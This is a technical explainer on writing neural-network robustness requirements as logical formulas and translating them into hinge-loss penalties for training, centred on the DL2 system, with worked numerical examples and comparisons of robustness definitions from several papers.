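# Encoding robustness requirements as hinge losses for training neural networks

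## Background: robustness requirements, logical formulas and hinge penalties

A neural network classifier takes an input, such as an image, and gives each class a score. Its answer is the class with the highest score. Training on labelled examples can make a classifier very accurate without making it robust. A change to the pixels too small for a person to notice is often enough to change the answer. Researchers call an input changed this way an adversarial example. A robustness requirement is a condition that rules out adversarial examples within a stated distance of known data.

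Engineers can check a requirement of this kind after training, but they can also build it into training. To do so, they write the requirement as a logical formula, turn each comparison in the formula into a number that measures how badly the network violates it, and train the network to reduce these numbers along with the ordinary error. A common choice is the hinge penalty, which is zero when the comparison holds and grows in proportion to the violation when it does not.

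### One requirement in detail

Fischer, Balunović and colleagues (2019), in *DL2*, work with a requirement that is short enough to take apart: every image within distance ε of a training image must give the true class a logit above δ. Write x for the training image, y for its true class and z for any other image. Then, for every z,

‖x − z‖∞ ≤ ε implies logit(z)_y > δ.

A logit is the raw score that the last layer of the network computes for a class. The softmax function converts logits to probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing by the sum of these powers. For example, logits of 3, 1 and 0 become probabilities of about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04.

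For images x and z, stored as lists of pixel values between 0 and 1, the L-infinity norm ‖x − z‖∞ measures the largest change to any single pixel. The L2 norm is the Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of squared changes. The two norms can rank the same changes in opposite order. In a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels (784 in total), shifting every pixel by 0.1 gives an L-infinity distance of 0.1 and an L2 distance of 2.8, while turning one black pixel white gives a distance of 1 in both norms. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, caution that no such distance perfectly measures how similar two images look to a person, so choosing a norm is a modelling decision.

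The norm ball around x is the set of all inputs whose distance from x is at most ε. In the L-infinity norm, this ball is a cube, because each pixel can change by up to ε independently of the others.

The output threshold δ sets how high the true class must score. A high logit does not guarantee the right answer, since another class may score higher, and adding 10 to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. A threshold on the probability avoids this problem if it is above 0.5, because no other class can then match the true class. Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property*, call the probability version strong classification robustness and recommend thresholds above 0.5 for this reason. The logit version is simpler to calculate with and is enough to show how the encoding works.

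Many other requirements have the same form. Flinkow, Casadio and colleagues (2025), in *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning*, write it as "for all x, P(x) implies Q(f(x))", where f is the network. The precondition P defines which inputs the requirement covers, and the postcondition Q is what the outputs must satisfy. In the image example, the precondition is that x lies in the norm ball, and the postcondition is the comparison of the logit with δ. For a network that advises pilots on avoiding collisions, the precondition might be that another aircraft is dangerously close, and the postcondition that the advice is not "clear of conflict".

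### And, or, not, implies

A comparison such as logit(z)_y > δ is either true or false, and a formula joins comparisons with a few connecting words. "A and B", a conjunction, is true when both parts are true. "A or B", a disjunction, is true when at least one part is true. "Not A" is true when A is false. "A implies B" is false only when A is true and B is false, so it is true whenever A is false. Robustness requirements need this property so that an image outside the norm ball cannot violate them, whatever its logit.

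Two rewriting rules remove "implies" from a formula. "A implies B" is equivalent to "not A, or B", and its negation is equivalent to "A and not B". Checking the four combinations of truth values for A and B confirms both rules.

| A: z is in the ball | B: logit is above δ | A implies B | not A, or B | A and not B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | true | false |
| true | false | false | false | true |
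| false | true | true | true | false |
| false | false | true | true | false |

The negation matters as much as the requirement itself. Since "not above δ" means "at most δ", the negated example reads

‖x − z‖∞ ≤ ε and logit(z)_y ≤ δ.

An image z that satisfies this line is a counterexample: it meets the precondition and violates the postcondition. The negation of "every z satisfies the requirement" is "some z does not", so the network fails the requirement at x exactly when at least one counterexample exists. Fischer and colleagues use this equivalence to restate the goal of training as finding weights that make counterexamples as rare as possible, rather than weights that make the formula true as often as possible.

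### The hinge penalty

Suppose δ is 2 and some image z in the ball gives the true class a logit of 1.4. The comparison fails by v = δ − logit(z)_y = 0.6. If the logit were 3, the comparison would hold and v would be −1. The hinge penalty, max(0, v), is 0.6 in the first case and 0 in the second.

Plotted against v, the hinge stays at 0 until v = 0, then rises in a straight line. Its slope, or gradient, is 0 for negative v and 1 for positive v. The slope is undefined at v = 0, so software picks a value there, usually 0.

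Those two slopes make the hinge usable in training. Gradient descent, the standard training method, repeatedly adjusts each weight in the direction that lowers the loss. Take a network with one weight w and logit w·z, and let w = 0.7 and z = 2. The logit is 1.4 and the penalty is 0.6. Raising w by a small amount lowers the penalty by twice that amount, so the gradient with respect to w is −2, and a step of size 0.1 moves w to 0.9. Now the logit is 1.8 and the penalty is 0.2. One more step brings w to 1.1 and the logit to 2.2. The penalty and its gradient are then both zero, so only the rest of the training loss affects the weight.

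The hinge does not count violations exactly, but it has a slope that gradient descent can follow. The zero-one count, which is 1 for each violation and 0 otherwise, is a more obvious measure and the one an engineer would eventually report. Its graph is a step, so its gradient is zero on both sides. For example, the count stays at 1 when the logit rises from 1.4 to 1.99, so the gradient doesn't show that the weight is moving in a useful direction.

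At a logit of exactly 2, the hinge is zero even though the requirement "above 2" is not met. Translating a strict comparison therefore requires an extra term or a small safety margin.

### Why "for every input" is the hard part

So far the image z has been given, but the requirement covers every z in the ball, and almost none of these images appear in the training data. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) concludes from this that networks cannot learn robustness from data alone.

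There are far too many permitted inputs to test them all. *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints* (Bastani, Vytiniotis and colleagues, 2016) uses an ε of 20 on the usual 0 to 255 pixel scale. Every pixel then has at least 21 permitted values, so a 784-pixel image has more than 10^1036 permitted variants. Random sampling takes little computation but is misleading. In experiments by Casadio and colleagues, more than 98% of randomly sampled inputs met the requirement, but a verifier could prove that the class stays the same throughout the ball for at most 1.5% of test images for networks with ordinary training.

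Cleverer exact methods are also limited. Many networks consist of ReLU units, which output max(0, s) for an incoming value s, the same function as the hinge. Katz and colleagues showed in their paper on the verifier Reluplex that deciding robustness for ReLU networks is NP-complete, which means that no known algorithm solves every case in time polynomial in the size of the network. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) reviews a result by Soltanalian that adding random noise to the weights does not make exact verification easy, so the difficulty is not confined to a few contrived networks with finely tuned weights.

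With the hinge, a requirement on every z in the ball holds at x when the largest penalty in the ball is zero, up to the detail about strict comparisons. For training, *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification* (Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds this worst penalty to the ordinary prediction loss. Nobody can compute the worst penalty exactly for a large network, but one can approximate it from below or from above. Suppose the true lowest logit in the ball is 1.7 and δ = 2, so the worst penalty is 0.3.

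One response is to search for a counterexample. The search starts at or near x and changes the image step by step to lower the logit of the true class. Most of this work relies on projected gradient descent (PGD), which moves the image back into the ball after each step. If the search gets the logit down to 1.9, training receives a penalty of 0.1, which is too small, but the counterexample is real. A search that finds nothing is dangerous because a stronger search might succeed. Defensive distillation had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but Carlini and Wagner then found adversarial examples for every image they tried on networks with that defence. Bastani and colleagues saw a related failure in training. A network trained on the adversarial examples from one algorithm looked more robust when they tested it with that algorithm, but not with another.

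The alternative is to prove a bound, a number that the logit cannot fall below anywhere in the ball. One way to calculate it is to pass lower and upper limits through the network layer by layer. If the bound is above δ, the requirement holds for every image in the ball, including those never tested. But the bound can be lower than the true minimum, so a network that meets its requirement can still fail to get a proof. In the example, a bound of 1.2 is correct, since the true minimum is 1.7, but it gives a penalty of 0.8. According to *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026), complete verifiers settle every case but need exponential time at worst, while incomplete ones solve an easier, approximate problem in polynomial time and sometimes reach no verdict. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025)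 reports that networks of more than a few million neurons were still a challenge for verification tools as of late 2025.

### From support vector machines to DL2

Hinge penalties were used to train classifiers before they were used to encode robustness requirements. Cortes and Vapnik (1995), in *Support-Vector Networks*, wanted to separate two classes of points with a plane when no plane separates them perfectly. They gave each training point a deviation, the amount by which it falls short of being on the correct side with a margin of 1. Minimising the number of errors is NP-complete in general, so they minimised the sum of the deviations, which can be done efficiently. For a point with label t = ±1 and score s, the smallest possible deviation is max(0, 1 − t·s), a hinge penalty for the comparison t·s ≥ 1. The term soon appeared in Gentile and Warmuth's *Linear Hinge Loss and Average Margin*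 (1998), which proved bounds on the "linear hinge loss" of several learning algorithms and converted them into bounds on the number of mistakes.

The connection with logic is clearest in *Hinge-Loss Markov Random Fields and Probabilistic Soft Logic* (Bach, Broecheler and colleagues, 2015). Its models assign degrees of truth between 0 and 1 to statements, such as statements about who is friends with whom. A rule such as "A and B imply C" is rewritten as "not A, or not B, or C" and given a hinge penalty of max(0, A + B − C − 1), called its distance to satisfaction. If A = 0.9, B = 0.8 and C = 0.4, the penalty is 0.3. A weighted sum of these penalties scores the whole set of rules. Each penalty is a hinge of a linear expression, so the sum is convex and every local minimum is also a global minimum.

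Convexity also limits which conditions the sum can express. For example, no sum of linear hinges in a probability p can encode the condition that p is either below 0.1 or above 0.9, because a convex penalty that is zero at 0.05 and at 0.95 must be zero everywhere in between. Fischer and colleagues say the method of Bach and colleagues covers only conjunctions of linear constraints over variables between 0 and 1.

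Carlini and Wagner applied the hinge to adversarial examples in 2017. They kept the network fixed and searched for a small change to the image that would make the network choose a target class t. Their loss adds the size of the change to a multiple of max(0, largest other logit − logit of t), which reaches zero once no other class scores above t. They compared seven candidates for this second term and found the hinge on logits the most effective. On handwritten digits, with the hardest target class for each image, it always succeeded, whereas the same hinge on probabilities succeeded in 18% to 53% of cases, depending on how the search kept pixel values in range. Their measurements suggest that the hinge on probabilities did worse because it gives the search too little gradient at the start. Along the path from the original image to the adversarial one, the target's logit changes almost linearly,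 so its probability follows an S-shaped curve that is nearly flat at first.

DL2, a 2019 system by Fischer and colleagues, combined these approaches. Its formulas can compare any expressions that have a gradient almost everywhere, linear or not, and join the comparisons with "and", "or" and "not". It uses hinges for "at most" comparisons, adds penalties for "and", and multiplies them for "or". Multiplying the penalties allows a condition to have separate acceptable ranges. In one of their examples, a network sorts photographs into 100 classes, including baby, boy, girl, man and woman. The combined probability of those five must be either very small or very large, so that for an unclear photograph of a boy, the network divides the probability between classes such as boy and man, rather than boy and bicycle. A differentiable logic is a set of rules that turns a formula into a loss, and Flinkow,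 Capucci and colleagues count DL2 among the first designed for machine learning.

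## Writing the requirement as a formula

A differentiable logic can turn almost any formula into a loss, including a formula that a useless network satisfies. The engineer therefore has to choose a formula that rules out the failures that matter, and know which scale it uses for the network's outputs.

### Four candidate formulas

Casadio and colleagues compare four definitions of robustness. As before, x is a training image with true class y, and z is any input in the norm ball around it. All four definitions have the same precondition, ‖x − z‖ ≤ ε, but they differ in what they require of the output f(z).

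| Name | Postcondition for every z in the ball | Number to choose besides ε |
|---|---|---|
| Classification robustness | y has the highest score in f(z) | none |
| Strong classification robustness | f(z)_y > δ | δ |
| Standard robustness | ‖f(z) − f(x)‖ ≤ δ | δ |
| Lipschitz robustness | ‖f(z) − f(x)‖ ≤ L · ‖z − x‖ | L |

Standard and Lipschitz robustness compare the network's output at z with its output at x and don't use the true class, so they also apply to networks that predict a quantity instead of a class. For the same reason, a network that confidently classifies a cat as a truck throughout the ball satisfies standard robustness there. Casadio and colleagues prefer definitions that leave out the true class. They argue that a formula comparing f(z) with the correct label penalises a network for being wrong as well as for being fragile, so the weights on the two parts of the loss no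 longer control accuracy and robustness separately.

Classification robustness is the easiest of the four to explain, but it needs rewriting before training can use it. Its usual form is argmax f(z) = y, where argmax returns the position of the highest score. Like the zero-one count of violations, that position changes only in steps, so gradient descent has no slope to follow. Casadio and colleagues conclude that DL2 cannot model classification robustness at all. Fischer and colleagues had already given a way round this for DL2's query language, in which a statement about the predicted class becomes a conjunction of comparisons:

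f(z)_y > f(z)_i for every class i other than y.

With ten classes, the formula has nine comparisons, each requiring the true class's logit to be above another class's logit. Suppose there are three classes with logits (2.0, 2.5, −1.0), and the first is the true class. The comparison with the third class holds, but the comparison with the second fails by 0.5. If training raises the true logit to 2.1, argmax still returns the second class, but the violation shrinks to 0.4, and gradient descent can use that change. Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues train on a conjunction of this kind, but they require the true logit to be "at least" as large as each of the others, not "above" them.

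### Which formulas imply which

Lipschitz robustness implies standard robustness. Every input in the ball is within ε of x, so if the output moves by at most L times the input distance, it moves by at most εL. With ε = 0.1 and L = 10, the output moves by at most 1.

The converse fails because standard robustness doesn't depend on how far the input moved. Suppose a change of 0.001 in the input moves the output by 0.04. Standard robustness with δ = 0.05 allows this, but Lipschitz robustness requires L to be at least 40. Casadio and colleagues add that some models meet standard robustness and fail Lipschitz robustness for every L, though this is true only of functions with jumps or infinitely steep slopes. A ReLU network always has some finite L, although it may be too large to be useful.

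Neither standard robustness nor classification robustness implies the other. Casadio and colleagues illustrate this with an unclear handwritten digit that a network classifies as a 7 with 51% probability. If a small change lowers this to 49% and the answer becomes 9, classification robustness fails even though the output has barely changed. If the change instead raises the probability to 91%, the class stays the same, but standard robustness fails for any reasonable δ because the output has changed by 40 percentage points. They prefer standard robustness in both cases because they think a network should be unsure about an unclear image and noise should not make it confident.

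If no logit changes by more than δ within the ball around x, the gap between the true class's logit and the highest other logit shrinks by at most 2δ. So if the gap at x is larger than 2δ, the predicted class cannot change anywhere in the ball. For example, when δ = 1, a gap of 3 is enough.

Casadio and colleagues trained small networks with different formulas and used the verifier Marabou to check 200 test images for each. The table gives verified satisfaction, the percentage of images for which Marabou proved that no counterexample exists. Each cell lists the figure for Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothing) first, then the figure for German traffic signs.

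| Formula used in training | Classification robustness | Standard robustness | Lipschitz robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1.5 / 0.5 | 0.5 / 0.0 | 0 / 0 |
| strong classification | 2.0 / 1.0 | 1.0 / 0.0 | 0 / 0 |
| standard | 2.0 / 3.0 | 65.8 / 24.0 | 0 / 0 |
| Lipschitz | 34.0 / 4.5 | 100.0 / 97.0 | 0 / 0 |

Based on these results, they recommend training with the stronger formula, Lipschitz robustness, to verify the weaker one. But their settings favored Lipschitz training. With ε = 0.1, L = 10 and δ = 10, the Lipschitz formula allowed the output to move by at most 1, while the standard formula allowed 10. Some of the advantage may come from this tighter limit, and a run with δ = 1 would have separated its effect from that of the formula itself.

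The traffic-sign figures also show that a network can satisfy standard robustness without keeping the right class. The Lipschitz-trained network satisfied standard robustness on 97% of images but kept the right class throughout the ball on only 4.5%. With δ = 10, each score can move by up to 10, so the gap between two competing scores can shrink by 20, which is enough to change most answers.

### Logits, probabilities and log-probabilities

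Strong classification robustness is a strong requirement only when its threshold is set on a suitable scale. With the earlier logits (2.0, 2.5, −1.0), where the true class comes first, and δ = 1, the true logit of 2.0 meets the threshold even though the network gives the wrong answer. Softmax turns these logits into probabilities of about 0.37, 0.61 and 0.02, so a threshold of 0.5 on the true class's probability correctly rejects the output.

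A probability above 0.5 for the right class guarantees that the network predicts it, but a lower probability can also be enough. With probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, the first class wins without reaching 0.5, and among ten classes the winner may have little more than 0.1. On the probability scale, strong classification robustness with δ of at least 0.5 therefore implies classification robustness, but not the reverse. On the logit scale, neither implies the other. For example, the logits (0.3, 0.1, −1.0) give the right class but miss a threshold of 0.6. This difference explains why two papers appear to disagree about which formula is stronger. Casadio and colleagues assume a softmax layer and call the threshold formula stronger. Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues put the threshold on a logit and call classification robustness stronger, because the threshold "does not prevent label changes".

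In their measurements on Fashion-MNIST with ε = 0.2, networks trained for a logit above 0.6 reached a verified satisfaction of 99.0%, while the best verified satisfaction for classification robustness was 23.2%. The networks trained for the logit threshold had an accuracy of 86.7%, so the threshold must hold around many images that they misclassify.

The weak gradient that Carlini and Wagner met when they put the hinge on probabilities is also a problem in training when the network is badly wrong. The slope of a probability p with respect to its own logit is p(1 − p), or about 0.001 at p = 0.001, while the slope of log p is 1 − p, or 0.999. Rounding makes matters worse. If the true logit is 110 below the highest one, p is too small for the usual 32-bit format and becomes exactly zero. Software can avoid this by computing the log-probability directly from the logits:

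log p_y = logit_y − log(sum of e^logit_i over all classes i).

Fischer and colleagues use log-probabilities in their robustness experiments for numerical stability, so the threshold must be a log-probability too. Their formula compares a log-probability with δ, but their list of settings gives δ = 0.52. This must be a probability, because a log-probability is never above zero. The corresponding log-probability is −0.65. Using 0.52 in the formula without converting it would mean training for a condition that no network can meet.

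Casadio and colleagues left out the softmax layer because the verification tool Marabou could not handle it, and limited the raw scores to between −100 and 100 instead. A raw score that meets a threshold of 0.52 does not guarantee which class the network predicts. If training also applied the threshold to raw scores, that may partly explain why the formula helped so little in the table above.

Pairwise comparisons between logits avoid this problem. With k classes, the true class has a probability above 0.5 whenever its logit exceeds every other logit by more than log(k − 1), because each of the k − 1 other classes then has less than 1/(k − 1) of the true class's probability. For ten classes, the required margin is log 9, or about 2.2. This condition is somewhat stricter than necessary, but it uses only differences between logits, which a verifier for ReLU networks can handle.

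### Formulas that a useless network can satisfy

A network that ignores its input and always returns the same scores meets standard robustness for every δ and Lipschitz robustness for every L. If those scores are all equal to one another, it also meets the "at least" version of classification robustness, since every comparison is a tie.

The ordinary prediction loss rules out this constant network. For classifiers, this loss is usually the cross-entropy, the average of −log p over the training images, where p is the probability the network gives the true class. With ten equally common classes, a constant network has a loss of at least log 10, or about 2.30, while a network that always gives the true class a probability of 0.95 has a loss of about 0.05. Fischer and colleagues added a cross-entropy term in all their supervised experiments.

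A subtler trick is to divide every logit by 100. This makes every change in the logits 100 times smaller without affecting the predicted classes or the accuracy. Cross-entropy also prevents this. If the first class is correct, logits of (4, 0, 0) give it a probability of 0.96 and a loss of 0.04. After the division, the probability is 0.34 and the loss is 1.07, close to the 1.10 of a constant network with three classes.

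How much the prediction loss counteracts the logical penalty depends on their relative weights. Flinkow, Casadio and colleagues trained networks on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, for standard robustness with ε = 0.3 and δ = 0.05. They measured constraint security, the share of test points for which an attack finds no counterexample.

| Training | Accuracy (%) | Constraint security (%) |
|---|---|---|
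| Ordinary | 99.30 | 0.49 |
| DL2 | 96.96 | 92.38 |
| Fuzzy logic (truth values between 0 and 1) | 86.27 | 92.18 |

The last two networks do equally well on constraint security, but one misreads more than four times as many digits as the other. Flinkow, Casadio and colleagues therefore choose the best training epoch by the product of their measures, including accuracy.

Adding 10 to every logit satisfies a threshold of 0.6 almost everywhere without changing the probabilities, so cross-entropy does not discourage it. A network can do this by raising the ten constants, or biases, in its last layer. Only weight decay, a common addition to training that pulls weights towards zero, counteracts this, and a mild setting barely opposes a shift of a few units. Writing the condition on log-probabilities or differences between logits prevents the problem, because the shift does not change them.

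### Preconditions other than norm balls

The L-infinity ball allows every input to change by up to the same amount. A box is more general because it gives each input z_i its own lower limit l_i and upper limit u_i, and requires l_i ≤ z_i ≤ u_i for all i. The ball is the special case with limits x_i − ε and x_i + ε.

Even for images, the plain ball is slightly wrong because it contains points that are not valid images. If pixels run from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.1, a pixel of 0.05 could fall to −0.05. Fischer and colleagues intersect the ball with the set of valid images, as do Flinkow, Casadio and colleagues, so this pixel can only range from 0 to 0.15. Without that step, training would spend effort on counterexamples that no camera could produce.

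Separate limits are essential when the inputs have different units. Flinkow, Casadio and colleagues study a controller for a gliding drone with six inputs, including a vertical velocity between −0.61 and −0.04 metres per second and a horizontal position between 0.48 and 41.71 metres. A change of up to 0.1 in either direction covers about 35% of the velocity range but only about 0.5% of the position range, so no single ε suits both. A box can also describe a situation without referring to a data point, as in the requirement for the aircraft adviser. Language inputs are harder to handle, because a ball around the numerical representation of a sentence may contain no other valid sentence.

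Joining two boxes with "and" gives their intersection, which is also a box. Joining them with "or" usually doesn't give a box, but the engineer can split the requirement, since "(A or B) implies Q" is equivalent to "A implies Q, and B implies Q".

Some conditions do not fit any box. For example, the drone should follow the line y = −x, where x and y are now its horizontal and vertical positions, and the controller should pitch it down when it is far above the line. "Far above" naturally means y ≥ 2 − x. This limit on y depends on x, so the region has a diagonal boundary, while the sides of a box are parallel to the axes. Flinkow, Casadio and colleagues replace x in the limit with its value at a data point. At a data point with x = 10, the condition becomes y ≥ −8, which fits in a box. But if the box leaves x free over its full range, it also includes x = 1, y = −7, which is 6 metres below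 the line, and the formula then requires the drone to pitch down there too. The researchers acknowledge that boxes are not the most precise description of a region, and mention convex hulls as a more accurate alternative that requires a lot of computation.

Fischer and colleagues allow some other shapes, such as L2 balls and the line segment between two training inputs. On that segment, they require the output probabilities to stay close to the corresponding mixture of the probabilities at the two ends.

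### Choosing the formula, ε and δ

1. Start from the failure to prevent. If it is a wrong class, use classification robustness as pairwise comparisons. If the network must also be confident, put a threshold of at least 0.5 on the probability and convert it to a log-probability. If there is no true class, as in regression or image hashing, use standard robustness. Lipschitz robustness suits cases where small changes must have proportionally small effects, but L is hard to interpret: few people can say what it means for class scores to move twice as far as pixels. Casadio and colleagues advise against both classification formulas where possible, because they can contradict themselves near the border between two classes. For a classifier whose users act on the label, that is a reason to choose ε carefully, and standard robustness alone is a poor substitute.

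2. Write the precondition. Use one ε only if all inputs share a scale, and otherwise take separate limits from the physical meaning of each input or from the data. Intersect the region with the valid inputs and check that something is left. In the drone data the pitch angle is always negative, so a precondition that asked for a positive angle would select nothing, and every network would satisfy the requirement.

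3. Choose ε from the changes the network should tolerate, then look for contradictions. If two training images of different classes are within 2ε of each other in the L-infinity norm, their balls overlap, and an image in the overlap would need two classes at once. For pixels between 0 and 1, an ε of 0.5 is always too large, because every ball then contains the same uniformly grey image. Report ε together with the network. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026), the report on a contest between verification tools, includes a benchmark of 60 robustness problems for six image classifiers, each posed at the radius that belongs to its model.

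4. Choose δ on a named output scale. Casadio and colleagues used 10 and Flinkow, Casadio and colleagues 0.05 for standard robustness, and neither number means anything without the range of the outputs. On probabilities, a δ of 1 permits every change to every class. To keep the class stable as well, measure the gaps between the true logit and its closest rival on the training data, and set δ below half the gap for most images.

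5. Try to cheat. Check whether the formula accepts a constant network, logits with 10 added to each, or logits divided by 100. If it does, and the prediction loss would not rise, change the formula before training.

6. Keep one written formula, with its ε and δ, for both training and verification. Affeldt, Bruni and colleagues (2026), in *A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory*, warn that translating a property into a training objective by hand leads to major discrepancies. If the verifier cannot handle part of the formula, such as the softmax, replace that part with a condition that implies it, and train on the replacement too.

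## Translating the formula into hinge penalties

DL2 translates a formula into a penalty that, for a given network and input, is zero when the formula is true and positive when it is false. It first gives each comparison in the formula a penalty, then combines these penalties according to the logical connectives, such as "and" and "or", that join the comparisons.

### The rules

The table gives the rules of Fischer and colleagues. Here s and t are terms (such as constants, logits or distances between images), A and B are formulas, L(A) is the penalty for A, and ξ is a positive constant.

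| Formula | Penalty |
|---|---|
| s ≤ t | max(0, s − t) |
| s ≠ t | ξ if s = t, otherwise 0 |
| s = t | max(0, s − t) + max(0, t − s) |
| s < t | max(0, s − t), plus ξ if s = t |
| A and B | L(A) + L(B) |
| A or B | L(A) · L(B) |

The rules for equality and strict comparison follow from the others. In DL2, s = t stands for "s ≤ t and t ≤ s". At most one of the two hinges is positive, so their sum is the absolute difference between s and t. Likewise, s < t stands for "s ≤ t and s ≠ t".

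Fischer and colleagues illustrate the equality rule with two numbers a and b between 0 and 1 that must both equal 1. At (0.2, 0.2) the penalty is 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6, and its derivative with respect to each number is −1, so gradient descent raises both. They contrast this with probabilistic soft logic, which turns the same condition into max(0, a + b − 1). This expression is flat around (0.2, 0.2), so an optimiser starting there cannot move.

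Fischer and colleagues set ξ to 1 in all their experiments and found that its value had little effect. The ξ term seldom influences training because two computed numbers are rarely exactly equal, and its gradient is zero whenever they differ.

The hinge measures violations in the units of the terms. Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan (2024), in *Comparing differentiable logics for learning with logical constraints*, point out that one might want 21 ≤ 20 to count as the same violation as 21,000 ≤ 20,000. DL2 gives these penalties of 1 and 1,000. For fuzzy logics, Flinkow et al. divide the difference by the sum of the two absolute values, which gives 1/41 in both cases. The gliding drone's controller has outputs between 0.181 and 0.193, so if the output must be at least 0.187, the hinge can never exceed 0.006. This penalty therefore needs a much larger weight than a penalty on logits.

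A table in the 2025 framework paper by Flinkow, Casadio and colleagues appears to swap the rules for "and" and "or", listing the product for "and" and the sum for "or". It also gives truth the value 0, so with a product, "A and B" would have a penalty of zero as soon as either part held. The original DL2 paper uses the sum for "and", as do the 2024 comparison and its shorter predecessor, *Comparing Differentiable Logics for Learning Systems* (Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan, 2023).

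The drone results suggest that the software does not share the table's mistake. One requirement is that the controller's output stay between 0.184 and 0.19. No output can be both below the lower limit and above the upper limit, so if the software multiplied the two hinges, the product would be zero for every network and training would have nothing to reduce. But training with DL2 raised constraint security for this requirement from 0% to 95.31%.

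### Moving "not" to the comparisons

The table has no rule for "not A" because the penalty of "not A" can't be calculated from the penalty of A alone. For example, the comparison "distance ≤ 0.1" holds at distances of 0.02 and 0.09, so its penalty is 0 at both. Its negation, "distance > 0.1", fails by 0.08 at the first distance and by 0.01 at the second. A rule that used only the penalty of A would have to return both values for the same input, 0, which no function can do.

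Before translating the formula, DL2 therefore moves each "not" inward until it reaches a comparison, then replaces both with the opposite comparison.

| Before | After |
|---|---|
| not (s ≤ t) | t < s |
| not (s < t) | t ≤ s |
| not (s = t) | s ≠ t |
| not (s ≠ t) | s = t |
| not (A and B) | (not A) or (not B) |
| not (A or B) | (not A) and (not B) |
| not (not A) | A |

"A implies B" needs no rule of its own, since it is equivalent to "not A, or B".

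Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan state this rule correctly in the 2024 comparison, but their table of derivatives lists DL2's implication as y(1 − x), where x and y are the penalties of A and B. That expression does not follow from the rules. If A fails by 0.5, the implication is true and its penalty should be zero, but y(1 − x) gives half the penalty of B. If A fails by 2, the result can be negative. Their conclusions about how the implication behaves in training therefore apply to this expression, not to DL2.

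### Why a penalty of zero means that the formula holds

Fischer and colleagues state as a theorem that L(A) = 0 if and only if A is true. The proof, by induction, first checks the comparisons and then shows that "and" and "or" preserve the property. It also relies on no penalty being negative.

1. Remove "implies" and move every "not" inward. Each rewriting step produces an equivalent formula and leaves "not" in front of something shorter, so the process ends with a formula that contains only comparisons, "and" and "or".

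2. Check the comparisons. The hinge max(0, s − t) is never negative, and it is zero exactly when s ≤ t. The penalty for s ≠ t is zero exactly when the terms differ, because ξ is positive. Equality and strict comparison are conjunctions of these, so step 3 covers them.

3. Suppose the claim holds for A and for B. Both penalties are then at least zero, so their sum is zero only if both are zero, which means that A and B are both true. This step would fail if penalties could be negative, since 3 and −3 also add up to zero.

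4. Under the same assumption, the product L(A) · L(B) is zero exactly when at least one factor is zero, which means that A or B is true.

Every formula consists of finitely many comparisons and connecting words, so these steps cover all of them.

Other researchers have since proved versions of this result more formally. *Logic of Differentiable Logics* (2023) proves that a zero penalty implies that the formula holds, for a version of DL2 with "and", "or" and quantifiers such as "for every". *Taming Differentiable Logics with Coq Formalisation* (2024) describes computer-checked proofs about several differentiable logics, including DL2. Affeldt and colleagues extend these proofs and confirm that DL2 agrees with ordinary true-or-false logic. They reverse the sign of every penalty so that larger values are truer, which is why their rule for "or" has a minus sign in front of the product.

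The theorem concerns exact real numbers. In 32-bit arithmetic, the product of two penalties of 10^−30 rounds to zero, although both comparisons fail.

Capucci, Atkey and colleagues (2026) raise a more serious objection in *Adequate Losses via Quantitative Linear Logic*. They argue that such a guarantee is of little use because the loss is never exactly zero in practice. They also argue that the guarantee does not explain why reducing the loss makes a network satisfy its requirement better, as experiments show it does. They propose a different logic, in which formulas hold to a degree, and prove that the loss corresponds to that degree for formulas without quantifiers.

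The objection has merit because the theorem does not constrain the size of a positive penalty. As DL2's own example shows, two formulas can fail equally badly but have very different penalties.

### The example as a product

The example requires that ‖x − z‖∞ ≤ ε implies logit(z)_y > δ. Write d for the distance and l for the true class's logit. Rewriting the implication gives "d > ε or l > δ", so the penalty is

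(max(0, ε − d) + ξ·[d = ε]) · (max(0, δ − l) + ξ·[l = δ]),

where a square bracket is 1 if the equation inside it holds and 0 otherwise. Let ε = 0.1 and δ = 2, and consider images that all give the true class a logit of 1.2.

| Distance d | Distance factor | Output factor | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.08 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.8 | 0.04 |
| 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.8 | 0.008 |
| 0.099 | 0.001 | 0.8 | 0.0008 |
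| 0.1 | ξ | 0.8 | 0.8 · ξ |
| 0.11 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |

All but the last of these images are counterexamples, and their logits are equally bad. But the penalty and its slope with respect to the logit both shrink as the image approaches the edge of the ball. At a distance of 0.09, raising the logit by 0.1 lowers the penalty by only 0.001. The literal translation therefore gives almost no weight to counterexamples just inside the edge.

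At the edge, the penalty reduces to ξ · 0.8, which is 0.8 when ξ = 1. But whether a computed distance equals ε exactly depends on rounding. In 64-bit arithmetic, moving a pixel from 0.1 to 0.2 gives a distance of exactly 0.1 and a penalty of 0.8. Moving it from 0.5 to 0.6 gives a distance slightly below 0.1 and a penalty of about 2 × 10^−17. Moving it from 0.3 to 0.4 gives a distance slightly above 0.1 and a penalty of zero.

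This matters because the worst images are often at the edge of the ball. Suppose the logit falls steadily with distance d from x in some direction, so that l = 3 − 18d. The lowest logit in the ball is then 1.2, at d = 0.1. A search for the largest product would instead return the image at about d = 0.078, where the logit is 1.6, because beyond that point the distance factor shrinks proportionally faster than the output factor grows. This counterexample misses the threshold by only 0.4, while the one at the edge misses it by 0.8.

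Affeldt and colleagues define a different implication for DL2, because the original implication is not a separate operation on penalties. In the original paper's sign convention, the new implication has the penalty max(0, L(B) − L(A)). Inside the ball, L(A) is zero, so the penalty is 0.8 at every distance up to 0.1. But the new implication also penalises some images outside the ball, where the requirement does not apply. At a distance of 0.15, for example, L(A) is 0.05 and the penalty is 0.75.

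### The negation as a sum

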